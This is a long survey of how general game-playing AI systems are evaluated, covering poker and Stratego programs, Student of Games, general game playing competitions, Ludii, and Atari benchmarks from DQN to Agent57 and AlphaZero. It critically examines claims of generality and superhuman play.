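1. In every situation a player could face, begin by choosing at random.
2. For each possible choice, compute what it would have earned against the other side's current strategy, supposing that the player had done everything to reach that situation. This supposition is the "counterfactual" part.
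3. Subtract what the current strategy earned there. The difference is the regret for not having made that choice, and the program adds it to a running total.
4. In the next round, play the choices with positive totals, in proportion to those totals. If there are none, choose at random.

In the modified game, both sides start by playing each move with probability 1/3. Against that mix, rock earns 1/3 on average, scissors 0 and paper −1/3, so only rock has positive regret and both sides switch to it completely. Against constant rock, paper would have earned 1. The positive regret totals are now 1/3 for rock and 2/3 for paper, which become the probabilities for the next round. After that, both sides play only paper, and then 60% paper and 40% scissors. The strategies keep changing, but their average over all rounds approaches 0.4 rock, 0.4 paper and 0.2 scissors. The guaranteed limit on the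 average's exploitability shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so a limit ten times lower takes a hundred times as many rounds.

A refined version of this method solved two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, which has just under 10¹⁴ decision points. The version with free bet sizes has more than 10¹⁶⁰. Programs for that version used to group similar hands and bets and solve the smaller game that resulted. Moravčík and colleagues report a test of four such programs, including top entries from the 2016 computer poker competition. These programs were among the best of their day when they played one another, but a technique that looks for weaknesses won more than 3,000 mbb per hand from each of them (an mbb is a thousandth of the big blind, the larger of the two forced bets). A player who folds every hand loses only 750 mbb per hand.

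### Searching over beliefs

Search works under hidden information if a position includes what everyone believes about the hidden cards. Brown and colleagues explain this with an imaginary game. Each of two players has one card from a deck of 52, but only a referee can see the cards. On each turn, a player announces how likely they would be to fold, call or raise with each card they might hold. The referee then picks an action using the probabilities announced for the player's actual card. Both players have heard the announcement, so they can work out from the action how likely each card now is.

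This game calls for the same strategies as the original, but the players have no secrets from each other. A position consists of the public record and 104 probabilities, one for each of the 52 cards that each of the two players might hold. A move consists of 156 probabilities, one for each of three actions with each of the 52 cards. These positions have the fixed values that the search previously lacked. In the modified rock-paper-scissors, announcing "always rock" leads to a position worth −1, announcing one third for each action leads to −1/3, and announcing 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 leads to 0.

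A program built on this idea looks a few moves ahead from the current beliefs and runs counterfactual regret minimization on that small tree. At the edge of the tree, a trained neural network estimates what each possible hand is worth. It repeats these estimates in every round of the minimization because changing the strategy changes the beliefs. The program then picks a move, updates the beliefs and starts over.

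Real opponents don't reveal their strategy, and guessing it is dangerous. Suppose the program calculates that the first player will choose rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.4001, 0.3999 and 0.2. The best reply is to play paper every time, for an average gain of 0.0001. An opponent who foresees this plays scissors and wins 2. DeepStack, by Moravčík and colleagues, avoids this problem by recording how much the opponent could have earned with each hand and looking for a strategy that doesn't let the opponent earn more with any of them. ReBeL, by Brown and colleagues, stops its calculation at a random round, so its play averages out to an equilibrium strategy.

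### What the poker programs proved

DeepStack looks ahead at most four actions, considers only a few bet sizes and decides in under five seconds on one graphics card. It beat professional players by a statistically significant margin over 44,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em.

Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, combined a strategy computed in advance with search during play. It beat four top professionals by 147 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 39. One of them, Dong Kim, lost by only 29, with a standard error of 78, so his result alone would not have shown that Libratus was better than him. ReBeL later beat Kim by 165 over 7,500 hands, with a standard error of 69. This is good evidence that ReBeL plays better than Kim but weak evidence that it plays better than Libratus, because the difference between the two systems' margins against Kim is only 1.3 times its standard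 error.

Pluribus defeated elite players at poker games with more than two participants. It computed several complete strategies in advance. When its search reached its depth limit, it assumed each player could choose whichever of those strategies suited them best for the rest of the hand.

Moravčík and colleagues call DeepStack "a general-purpose algorithm for a large class" of games with hidden information, but they tested it only on poker. Schmid and colleagues, several of whom had helped build DeepStack, later noted that DeepStack takes advantage of features of poker that other games lack, such as both players being able to see every bet. ReBeL's design also covers chess in principle, since it reduces to something like AlphaZero when nothing is hidden, but its published results are for poker and Liar's Dice.

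### Stratego, and two very different evaluations

In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. A hold'em player can hold 1,326 different hands, while the pieces in Stratego have more than 10³³ possible arrangements. The computation needed to search over public beliefs grows with the number of possible hands or arrangements, so the poker methods are infeasible for Stratego.

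*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, a program that plays without search. DeepNash learns by self-play, with a penalty for straying from a reference strategy. The penalty keeps play from cycling between strategies, as it can in rock-paper-scissors, so it settles on one. That strategy becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, an online gaming site, and came third in its rankings. It also won over 97% of its games against other programs. Perolat and colleagues write that DeepNash is robust against opponents who try to exploit it, but Stratego is too large for anyone to compute how exploitable the program is.

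Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, give reasons to doubt the Gravon result. Most strong players had left the site by the time DeepNash played there, and its final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents didn't know they were facing a program or that its strategy was fixed, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players who played it.

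Sokota and colleagues tested their own program, Ataraxos, much harder. Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, played it 20 times over three weeks. Niemeijer earned extra money for every win and draw and knew that Ataraxos would not adapt. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. It then won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship. Training cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash.

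Niemeijer beat DeepNash but lost heavily to Ataraxos, even though the two systems look about equally strong when judged by the programs they both played. Ataraxos played five of the programs that DeepNash had beaten, and won between 97 and 99 of 100 games against each.

Ataraxos searches by sampling likely arrangements of the opponent's pieces, playing each candidate move forward with simulated players who see only their own pieces, and shifting its strategy slightly toward the moves that did well. This raised its Elo rating from 2095 to 2218, but the shift has to be small. When Sokota and colleagues removed the penalty for straying from the trained strategy, the rating fell to 1733, because the search had found moves that worked against its own strategy but failed against other players. More search almost always helps in chess, but it can make a good player much worse in a game with hidden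 information.

Sokota and colleagues also applied the same techniques to three other games, retraining for each. Their systems beat three world champions at Barrage Stratego, a variant with eight pieces a side, and set records in the cooperative game Hanabi and the Chinese card game dou dizhu. This breadth is impressive, since the games include ones where players compete, cooperate or play in teams. But all four games have hidden information, so the results don't show how well the techniques would work in chess or Go.

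### One algorithm for both classes

Student of Games was an attempt to cover both games with hidden information and games without it. Schmid and colleagues combined counterfactual regret minimization with a search tree that grows toward promising moves, as AlphaZero's does, and trained the program by self-play on chess, Go, no-limit hold'em and Scotland Yard. In Scotland Yard, detectives chase a fugitive across London and see the fugitive's location only in certain rounds.

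Student of Games plays all four well. In Scotland Yard it won 55% of its games against the best earlier program, even though that program simulated 10 million continuations per move and Student of Games only 400. In poker it beat Slumbot, the strongest openly available program, by a tiny margin of 7 mbb per hand. The difference was large against a simple exploiting program that can only fold or call, which had won 522 mbb per hand from an earlier version of Slumbot but lost 434 to Student of Games.

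Student of Games was weaker than AlphaZero at chess and Go. Schmid and colleagues trained their own copy of AlphaZero with similar computing resources and rated both programs in tournaments. In chess, with 60,000 simulations each, AlphaZero was 172 Elo points ahead, which means scoring about 73% against Student of Games. In Go, with 16,000 each, the gap was 1,169 points. Even when AlphaZero had half as many simulations, Student of Games won just 2 of 400 games. Schmid and colleagues call the difference "the price of SoG's generality" and suspect that regret minimization is a less efficient way to search when nothing is hidden.

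The program also differed slightly between the four games. Each time the search extends its tree, it adds only the most promising move in chess and Go, but every move in poker and Scotland Yard, where good play may require a mix of moves. Someone has to tell the program which class of game it is playing. In poker, its designers also restricted its own play to folding, calling and one randomly chosen bet size. These adjustments are small compared with building a new program for each game, but the result is still one method trained separately on each game rather than one trained player that can move between them.

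Another way to link the classes is to reuse part of a program built for one of them. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) presents Obscuro, the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board. Obscuro uses the chess engine Stockfish to evaluate positions but replaces Stockfish's search with methods designed for hidden information.

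### Whether hidden information needs special algorithms

For about a decade, most researchers assumed that ordinary reinforcement learning fails in this class of games and designed special methods for it. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*. Policy-gradient methods, which are standard for many other problems, make a choice more likely when it leads to good results and less likely when it leads to bad ones. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that these methods had done badly only because nobody had tuned them properly.

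"Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games" compared three ordinary policy-gradient methods with four methods designed for hidden information. It used five games, including Liar's Dice and a version of tic-tac-toe in which players can't see each other's moves. Each game has between 6 and 27 million distinguishable situations, which is few enough to compute exactly how much a strategy would lose to its best possible opponent (its exploitability). Every method used the same neural network and was tested with 50 settings per game, and the best five settings were then run ten more times each. Over 7,000 training runs, none of the specialized methods did better than the ordinary ones, and most did much worse.

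One of the three methods shows why they can work. In each update it picks the strategy that maximizes:

average value of its choices − α × (distance from a reference strategy) − (1/η) × (distance from the current strategy)

The second term keeps play varied if the reference is random play, and the third prevents large jumps. Naive self-play fails because each player keeps adjusting to the other's latest strategy, and the two terms together dampen this cycle. The other two methods have similar terms, but researchers used to set the one that encourages variety too low for games with hidden information.

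Rudolph and colleagues caution that their evidence is limited. Four of their five games resemble each other, they tested only one method from each specialized family although dozens of variants exist, and they stopped training after 10 million steps. They were also tuning methods they expected to lose, so they published every run. Later results support their finding. Ataraxos learns this way, as does the program in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026), which plays a real-time strategy game with a hidden map. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. In *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) let a policy-gradient program continue training during play, and it won over 80% of its Battleship games against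 an opponent that did not keep training.

If Rudolph and colleagues are right, one learning method may suit both classes of games, which would make a general system easier to build. But a claim that a system is general would still need the same evidence. Policy-gradient methods looked very poor under one choice of settings and excellent under another, and researchers had to compute exact exploitability to tell the difference.

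### More than two players, and shared interests

Exploitability has a clear meaning only when two players have opposed interests. With three players, someone who follows an equilibrium strategy perfectly can still lose, because an equilibrium ensures only that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Suppose three people each choose heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two gives each of them a point. Choosing at random is an equilibrium, and everyone breaks even on average. But if two players always choose heads and the third still chooses at random, the third will differ from them half the time and lose an average of 1 point per round.

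Schmid and colleagues limit their guarantees to two-player games. Pluribus succeeded at poker with more than two players without such a guarantee, so evidence of strength in games of that kind has to come from results against many different groups of opponents.

When players' interests coincide, none of them is trying to exploit the others, but they can still fail to coordinate. If two players score a point for choosing the same side of the road, "both left" and "both right" are both perfect equilibria, yet a player who chooses left scores nothing with a partner who chooses right. The same problem arises in Hanabi. Ataraxos averages 24.65 out of 25 points in the two-player game when both players are Ataraxos, but that score doesn't predict how it would do with an unfamiliar partner. In Diplomacy, seven players form and break alliances, so they face both exploitation and failures to coordinate.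 A program called Cicero reached human level in the full game by combining strategic search with a language model that negotiated with people, and demonstrating that level required playing with people.

### What a test of both classes has to include

A claim that covers both perfect-information and hidden-information games needs results from both, from the same system, with a record of every setting that changed between them. In perfect-information games, playing the strongest specialist shows how much strength the system has given up. Student of Games was 1,100 points ahead of the next program below it at Go, so it would have looked excellent if AlphaZero had not been in the tournament.

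At least one of the hidden-information games should be small enough for exploitability to be computed exactly. Rudolph and colleagues have released software that does this for their five games in under two minutes, so computing time is no longer much of a reason to skip it. A program that searches during play has no stored strategy to examine, but one can be reconstructed from its searches. Schmid and colleagues ran their search in every situation of Leduc poker, combined the answers into a complete strategy, and did this 50 times to see how much chance affected the result.

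In games as large as Stratego, testers have to rely on opponents to find a system's weaknesses. These opponents should know that the system's strategy will not change, play against it many times and be rewarded for winning. It also helps to train a program to exploit the system. If that program fails, the system may still have weaknesses that a better exploiter could find. Ordinary wins are even weaker evidence, because the opponents may share the system's blind spots or never think to test them.

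Of the systems described here, Student of Games comes closest to meeting the standard for both classes. Its results support a claim about one algorithm, retrained for each game, in contests between two opposed sides. Games with more players or shared interests need separate tests with unfamiliar opponents and partners.

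## Competitions in which the games are announced only at play time

The developers of Student of Games knew which four games it would play, so they could adjust the program for each one. Since the early 1990s, other researchers have tried to prevent such adjustments by holding competitions in which the games are kept secret until the programs are finished. Each program then gets a new game and has a little time to study it before playing.

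### Metagame and Zillions of Games

Pell (1992) argues in *METAGAME* that when a program wins at chess, its programmers have usually done the interesting work. They decided what makes a position good, and the program only calculates, so its victories may be better evidence of the programmers' abilities than of its own. Pell imagines a researcher who will soon receive the rules of some game and must quickly write a program to play it for money. Experts on game-playing programs can hand over the best chess program if the game is chess, but if nobody has studied the game, much of their advice is to find a human expert first.

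Pell proposed a tournament in which programs receive the rules of new games at the start. Human designers could invent the games, but developers would then have to guess what the designers might think of. Pell preferred a public program that generates games at random, so that developers would know the distribution of games but could not prepare for a particular one.

A companion paper, *METAGAME in Symmetric Chess-Like Games* (1992), presents such a generator. All its games are for two players, who both see the whole board and follow the same rules. The class includes chess, checkers and shogi. The games differ in board size, the goal, and how pieces move and capture. On some boards the left and right edges connect, so a rook can leave on one side and come back on the other.

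Pell also wrote METAGAMER, a player that analyses the rules of a new game and builds an evaluation function (a formula that estimates how good a position is) for use in an ordinary search. Pell (1993), in *Strategy generation and evaluation for meta-game playing*, reports that its estimates of each piece's value resembled experts' estimates for known games, and that it played competitively the first time it tried a game. This was promising, but Pell had designed the class, the generator and the player, and so knew what kind of game to expect. Pell also warned that in such a restricted class, a naive but fast program might beat more sophisticated ones.

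Zillions of Games, a commercial program from 1998, lets users write the rules of a new game and then play it against the computer. It came with more than 300 games and puzzles, according to Sacré. It plays fairly only when nothing is hidden, because in card games it looks at everyone's cards. Its makers call its play strong, but *Metagame and General Game Playing*, a page on a personal website, notes that they don't explain how it works.

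### The AAAI competition and its language

In 2005, Michael Genesereth of Stanford University started an annual General Game Playing competition, with Nathaniel Love and Pell as co-authors of its first description. It took place at major AI conferences, beginning with that of the association AAAI. The organizers wrote every game in the Game Description Language (GDL), which is based on formal logic. These lines are part of a description of tic-tac-toe:

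```
(init (cell 1 1 blank))

(<= (legal ?player (mark ?row ?column))
    (true (cell ?row ?column blank))
    (true (control ?player)))

(<= (next (cell ?row ?column x))
    (does white (mark ?row ?column)))
```

Words with a question mark are variables, and the arrow means "if". The first line makes one corner of the grid blank at the start. The next rule allows a player to mark a cell if the cell is blank and it is that player's turn. Under the last rule, a cell that white marks will contain an x in the next position. Other rules define when the game ends and how many points each player gets.

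Genesereth and Björnsson (2013), in *The International General Game Playing Competition*, say that a full description takes under 50 lines for tic-tac-toe and several hundred for chess. Descriptions are long because GDL has no built-in boards or arithmetic, so each one must define even that 3 comes after 2. The lines above don't specify that the cells form a grid, so a program has to extract an idea such as distance from the logic before using it.

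At the start of a match, each program receives the description of the game's rules, its role (such as white) and two time limits. The start clock limits how long it can study the rules (90 seconds, for example), and the play clock limits how long it can take over each move (30 seconds, for example). The description doesn't include the game's name, so even a program with a stored chess strategy would first have to recognize chess. After each turn, a referee program sends out all the players' moves. If a player doesn't answer in time, the referee makes a legal move for it.

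The original GDL can't describe dice or hidden cards, although it allows simultaneous moves. In 2010, Michael Thielscher published an extension called GDL-II, which adds two keywords. One introduces a player called "random", who deals cards or rolls dice, and the other specifies what each player sees. GDL-II can therefore describe Texas hold'em.

The competition made little use of GDL-II. Three years after GDL-II was published, Genesereth and Björnsson still listed chance and hidden information among future variations, and knew of only "rudimentary players" for such games. Sacré's definition of general game playing includes games with hidden information, so it is broader than what the competition tested.

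### From evaluation functions to simulation

Between 10 and 15 programs entered each year. The preliminary rounds included single-player puzzles and multiplayer games, and the best eight programs advanced to playoffs with only two-player games. According to AAAI's *General Game Playing Competition*, each program in 2007 was to play about 80 matches before the final, and the winner's programmer would receive $10,000.

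The first winner, in 2005, was Jim Clune's Cluneplayer. It built an evaluation function for each game out of general features, such as how many legal moves a player has, and set each feature's weight by playing practice games during the start clock. This method failed badly in the last game of the 2006 competition, a form of checkers with compulsory captures. Cluneplayer had given a large weight to limiting its opponent's moves, and the best way it found to do that was to sacrifice its own pieces, usually without being able to recapture. The 2006 title went to Fluxplayer, by Thielscher and Stephan Schiffel, which also relied on general features.

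CadiaPlayer, from Reykjavik University, won in 2007 and 2008 with Monte Carlo tree search, and won again in 2012. The method doesn't need to know in advance whether having many moves is an advantage, because a sacrifice that loses the game shows up as losses in the simulated continuations. Genesereth and Björnsson call the method's effect dramatic and report that almost every later program used some version of it. Björnsson helped build CadiaPlayer, so he isn't a neutral judge, but competitors copied the method, which is good evidence that it worked.

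A single title is weak evidence that the winner was the best program, because a playoff match typically consisted of three games. If there are no draws, a program with a 60% chance of winning each game against any opponent wins a best-of-three match 65% of the time, and three such matches in a row only 27% of the time. CadiaPlayer's three titles are much stronger evidence that it was the best program.

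The titles also don't show how well the winners played by any outside standard. Genesereth and Björnsson say that newer programs easily beat the early ones, but give no ratings. The competition included demonstration matches between the winning program and a person. The person won the first and the program won all the others up to 2012, but so few matches against individual volunteers are weak evidence of how the programs compare with people in general.

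### The General Video Game AI competition

A competition for video games followed in 2014. Perez, Samothrakis and colleagues write in *The 2014 General Video Game Playing Competition* that the competition's test "can be seen as an approximation of General Artificial Intelligence". The games are simple and two-dimensional, similar to 1980s arcade games, and their designers write them in a special description language.

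*General Video Game AI* (Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes the competition's tracks. In the planning tracks, for one or two players, a program can't read the rules but can use a simulator to find out what a move would do. It has one second to prepare and 40 milliseconds for each move. The learning track, added in 2017, provides no simulator, so programs have to learn from playing. Two other tracks are for programs that design levels or rules. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) points out that the planning programs receive a list of objects and positions, so they don't have to interpret the screen.

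The organizers divide the games into sets of ten, with five levels per game. Developers can practise on the public sets. They can also submit a program to a secret validation set and see its provisional rank but not the games. A second secret set determines the final ranking.

YOLOBOT, Return42 and YBCriber each won one of the three single-player planning contests held in 2015, which used different secret sets of games. Changes to the programs between contests may explain some of the difference in winners. YOLOBOT was the most consistent, winning four of the eight single-player contests from 2014 to 2018. It first checks whether the game involves chance. If so, it uses Monte Carlo tree search; otherwise it searches for a complete solution, following the most promising path first. Return42 also switches between two methods in this way. The success of these programs is evidence for combining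 specialized methods rather than evidence that one method suits every game.

Even the best programs rarely won more than about half of their games in a competition set, and they almost never won some of the games. Variants of Monte Carlo tree search struggled to win more than 25% of the time across the whole collection of more than a hundred games. In one experiment, giving the search up to 30 times as much computing time improved its results only marginally. Most refinements helped in some games and not in others. For example, repeating each action several times made the search worse on average, but in a few games the search lost every attempt without this change. Perez-Liebana and colleagues conclude that the methods of the time were not truly general, a more sober assessment than that of the 2014 paper.

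### Ludii and traditional games

Researchers at Maastricht University wanted to build a database of the world's traditional strategy games, but GDL was too cumbersome. *An Empirical Evaluation of Two General Game Systems* (2019) calls using it for this purpose "not feasible". The researchers instead developed Ludii, a system that describes games with ludemes, which are ready-made building blocks such as a type of board, a way of moving or a winning condition. *Modern Techniques for Ancient Games* (2021) explains that each ludeme corresponds to a piece of program code, so the computer can turn a description directly into a working game.

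*Ludii* (2019) explains that the project set out to model the 1,000 most influential traditional games. These include card and dice games, so the range is wider than that of the original GDL. *Ludii as a Competition Platform* (Stephenson, Piette and colleagues, 2019) proposed using the system for contests. The first took place in 2022, six years after the last Stanford competition. Sacré, whose supervisor is one of Ludii's developers, reports that most research on general game playing now uses Ludii.

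Ludemes make descriptions shorter and easier for people to read, but they also contain more human analysis. If "three in a line" is a standard building block, a developer can prepare a strategy for every game that uses it, whereas a GDL player has to work out the line pattern from the logical rules. Traditional games are well known, so using them unchanged in a test loses much of the benefit of keeping the games secret.

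### Secrecy did more than numbers

Perez-Liebana and colleagues describe the Simulated Car Racing Competition, in which everyone knew the game. Over more than five years, the submitted programs became faster, but they also contained more and more engineering specific to that game. Developers of video game players could not tailor their programs this way to ten games they had never seen.

The learning track shows the problem more directly. In 2018 its organizers announced the three games in advance and kept only three of the five levels of each game secret. The table shows scores on the secret levels of the first game.

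| Program | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, a neural network trained on levels 1 and 2 | 61.5 | −1 | 0.3 |
| The contest's winner, also a learning program | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Random moves | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| OLETS, a planning program with the simulator | 41.7 | 48.6 | 3.1 |

Level 3 closely resembled level 2, on which the network had trained. On level 3 the network beat even the planning program, but on the other two levels it did only about as well as random play. A contest using only level 3 would have made the network look excellent.

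Stephenson, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *A Continuous Information Gain Measure to Find the Most Discriminatory Problems*, analysed nearly four million playthroughs by 27 programs on 108 games from the video game collection. They found that a handful of well-chosen games could distinguish the programs almost as well as the whole collection. This doesn't show that a handful is enough to establish generality, because games that don't separate today's programs may expose a weakness in a future one.

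Nobody has run the same contest with and without secrecy, so the size of its effect is unknown. Secrecy requires new games for every event, because developers have already seen the old ones. It also doesn't stop developers who know the class of games from preparing for what those games have in common. In the video games, they could count on some objects being harmful and others being worth collecting.

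### The choice of games can decide the winner

The result of a competition can depend heavily on which games the organizers choose. Stephenson and colleagues found that for almost any of the same 27 programs, they could choose a set of games that would make it the winner. Programs that scored well on most other games tended to score badly on a group of games that award points only near the end. The whole collection could also be biased, since nobody knows whether it represents all possible games.

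*Deceptive Games (2018)* describes games designed to lead programs away from the best strategy. When researchers ran the competition's entrants on them, the rankings differed significantly from the official ones. In another experiment, researchers kept the same games but made the simulator inaccurate or sometimes ignored the program's chosen move. Simple example programs that came with the software moved to the top of the rankings, and several strong entrants dropped. YOLOBOT and Return42 did especially badly because they plan long sequences of moves that a single unexpected event can ruin. However, some programs did well under nearly all conditions, so the rankings were not arbitrary.

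The scoring rule also affects how well a competition rewards breadth. For each game, the video game competition awards 25 points for first place, 18 for second, 15 for third, 12 for fourth and so on down to 1 for tenth. A program that comes first in five of ten games and outside the top ten in the rest gets 125 points, which beats the 120 points for a program that comes fourth in all ten, although the second program has the better claim to breadth.

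In the AAAI competition, the organizers wrote and selected the games. Around 2012 they began to include more games made of independent parts. If a player has 10 possible moves in one part and 20 in another and makes both at once, an ordinary search has to consider 200 combinations every turn. A program that recognizes that the parts are independent can search them separately. A competition with many such games would favor programs that analyse the structure of the rules, even if Monte Carlo tree search were better at all other games.

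### General within one class of games

All the games in the original GDL are finite, free of chance and, apart from simultaneous moves, fully visible. They cover three of the twelve classes formed by sorting games by hidden information, chance and interests. The playoffs narrowed the range further by using only two-player games. The video games add chance and time pressure, but they are small, and Perez-Liebana and colleagues acknowledge that the description language limits how complex they can be. CadiaPlayer and YOLOBOT were therefore general within their competitions' classes of games, but their victories are not evidence of how well they would play poker or negotiate.

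These competitions are not evidence about practical problems either. In 2013, Genesereth and Björnsson wrote that the technology behind general game playing was not yet widely used elsewhere. They expected this to change as the games became more like real problems. They also described a harder kind of contest, in which programs must work out the rules themselves. Today's ARC Prize contest requires this.

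Supporters of these competitions can reply that a fair comparison required the narrow range of games. With a common formal language, every program receives exactly the same rules, and a referee program can determine whether a move is legal. A losing program's developers can't blame ambiguous rules. Language models can now translate English rules into code, but a translation error would be hard to distinguish from bad play.

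This is a good argument for exact rules, but it doesn't justify leaving out chance and hidden information. GDL-II can describe both just as exactly, and it was available for the last six years of the Stanford competition.

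## Records on fixed sets of well-known games

Many developers report results on a fixed list of famous games rather than on secret ones. Anyone can repeat such a test, but developers can also prepare their systems for it. The best-known claims of this kind concern Atari video games, classical board games and, more recently, chess and poker played by language models.

### Atari and "human-level" play

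The Atari 2600, a games console from 1977, has 128 bytes of memory and a joystick with one button. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) presented software that lets a program play the console's games in *The Arcade Learning Environment*. The program receives the screen image, chooses one of 18 joystick actions and gets any change in the score as its reward.

Bellemare and colleagues wanted games that were varied enough to support a claim of generality, interesting enough to resemble practical problems, and made by people with no part in the research. As a safeguard, they proposed that developers adjust their methods on five games and then test them on 50 others, ideally only once. Under this procedure, one of their own methods, which tried to recognize objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the five training games but much worse on the rest.

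Each game has its own scoring scale, so raw scores can't be averaged. The usual solution comes from a 2015 paper on a system called DQN, by Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. DQN is a neural network that looks at the last few screens and estimates how much reward each joystick action will eventually bring. Its human-normalized score in a game is:

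100 × (DQN's score − random play's score) / (human's score − random play's score)

Random play therefore gets 0, and the human, a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours, gets 100. Mnih and colleagues counted 75 or more as "human-level", and DQN reached that on 29 of 49 games. They summarised its play across all 49 games as "comparable to that of a professional human games tester", although it fell short of their threshold on 20 of them. DQN did worst in Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring at all. In DeepMind's announcement, *From Pixels to Actions*, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) called the tester a "professional human player", which suggests someone who competes at these games for a living.

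Mnih and colleagues trained a separate DQN network on each game, for the equivalent of about 38 days of play, using the same network design and settings every time. They chose the settings by testing them on five games, then kept them for the other 44. The results on those 44 games are good evidence that the method works on games it wasn't tuned for, but they aren't evidence that a network trained on one game can play another.

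### Memorized moves and world records

In the original software, a game always started the same way, and the same joystick moves always led to the same result. A program could therefore get a high score by memorizing a sequence of moves. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues demonstrated this in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) with a program called the Brute, which records everything it has tried and repeats the best sequence so far, with occasional random changes. In an earlier evaluation, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

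Machado and colleagues then added "sticky actions", which give the game a 25% chance at every step of repeating the player's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The table shows average scores with and without sticky actions.

| Game | Brute, normal | Brute, sticky | DQN, normal | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
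| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

With sticky actions, the Brute's scores fell sharply and DQN's hardly changed, so DQN had learned to respond to what was on the screen. Without sticky actions, a tester who looked only at Asterix and Space Invaders would have ranked the Brute first.

A larger problem was that the human tester scored far below the best human players. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, collected the human world records for 58 games. On the scale where the tester gets 100, the median world record is about 4,400. Rainbow, a successor to DQN that combines six improvements, had a median of about 200 on that scale, which looks superhuman. With the world record set to 100 instead, Rainbow's median was about 3. Rainbow beat the record in three of the 58 games, and the paper's improved version of Rainbow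 beat it in four.

Time limits hid part of this gap. Most tests stopped a game after 5 or 30 minutes, whereas record holders played for hours. In easy games such as Atlantis, a good program never dies, so its score depends mainly on how long the test lasts. Toromanoff and colleagues removed the limit and ended a game early only if the program went five minutes without a reward.

DQN and many of its successors count every reward during training as 1, 0 or −1, so that the same settings suit games with very different scores. This technique damaged play in some games. In Bowling, it makes knocking down ten pins one at a time worth more than a strike, and the program learned to avoid strikes.

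A world record is a harsh standard because it is the best of a huge number of attempts by the most dedicated players, while a program's result is an average over many games. Rainbow's median of 3 therefore doesn't show that it plays worse than most people. It beat the tester in more than half of the games, but the tester was one person with two hours of practice, so this result supports a much weaker claim than "superhuman".

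### Agent57

By 2019 the best programs beat the human tester on 51 or 52 of the 57 games in the standard Atari list, but often learned nothing in the others. In *Agent57*, Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) presented the first program to beat the tester on all 57, which they trained separately on each game.

Agent57 learns 32 strategies for a game at once. Some put a high value on reaching unfamiliar situations, which helps in games where points are rare, and others are based only on the score. The strategies also differ in how much weight they give to distant rewards. The program tracks which strategies have scored well recently and uses those more often. The weight on distant rewards matters in Skiing, where the penalty for missing a gate comes only at the end of the run. A related program with a fixed, very long planning horizon could beat the tester at Skiing, but the same setting made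 it unstable across the other games. Agent57 adjusts its planning horizon for each game without tuning by hand.

MuZero, another DeepMind program, had a higher mean human-normalized score than Agent57 (5,662 to 4,766), even though it did no better than random play in Venture. When each game's score is capped at 100, Agent57 averages 100 and MuZero 89.9. Uncapped averages are especially misleading here because the games' maximum scores differ so much. A perfect run in Skiing scores only 108 on the human-normalized scale, while MuZero scored more than 27,000 in Beam Rider.

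Agent57 needed 78 billion frames to pass the tester in Skiing, which is about 41 years of continuous play at the console's 60 frames per second. Later programs learned much faster. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that its program, MEME, averaged about 83,700 points in Alien after a billion frames, compared with about 3,100 for Agent57 after the same amount of training. A claim about Agent57's level therefore means little without a figure for its training.

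The record of 57 out of 57 is also weaker evidence of how the system would do on a 58th game than it seems. Badia and colleagues measured the effect of each design change on ten difficult games from the same list, so they used the list for development as well as testing. For each game, they averaged the scores across their training runs and reported the highest point that average reached. Machado and colleagues had warned against choosing the best point in training because it favors lucky measurements and hides unstable learning.

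*A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) argues that even after Agent57, programs were far from superhuman, and gives world records for all 57 games. In presenting Agent57, Badia and colleagues had claimed only to beat the "standard human benchmark" and had already acknowledged that all current programs were far from the best possible play in some games.

### AlphaZero and the word "general"

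*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero's algorithm as "general" in its title. The search method, the basic network design and almost all the settings were the same for chess, shogi and Go, but Silver and colleagues "trained a separate instance of AlphaZero for each game". Training took 9 hours for chess, 12 for shogi and 34 for Go, with 5,000 specialized processors generating the practice games. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well.

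AlphaZero learned without human games or advice, but its developers did build in several things:

- The complete rules, which the search uses to work out the position after each move and to recognize the end of a game.
- A way of describing positions as a stack of grids. Go needs 17 grids and chess needs 119, including some for castling rights and repeated positions.
- A way of describing moves. In chess, 56 grids cover moves in straight lines and diagonals, 8 cover knight moves and 9 cover promotion to a piece other than a queen.
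- The typical number of legal moves, which sets how much randomness the search adds during training.
- A maximum game length.

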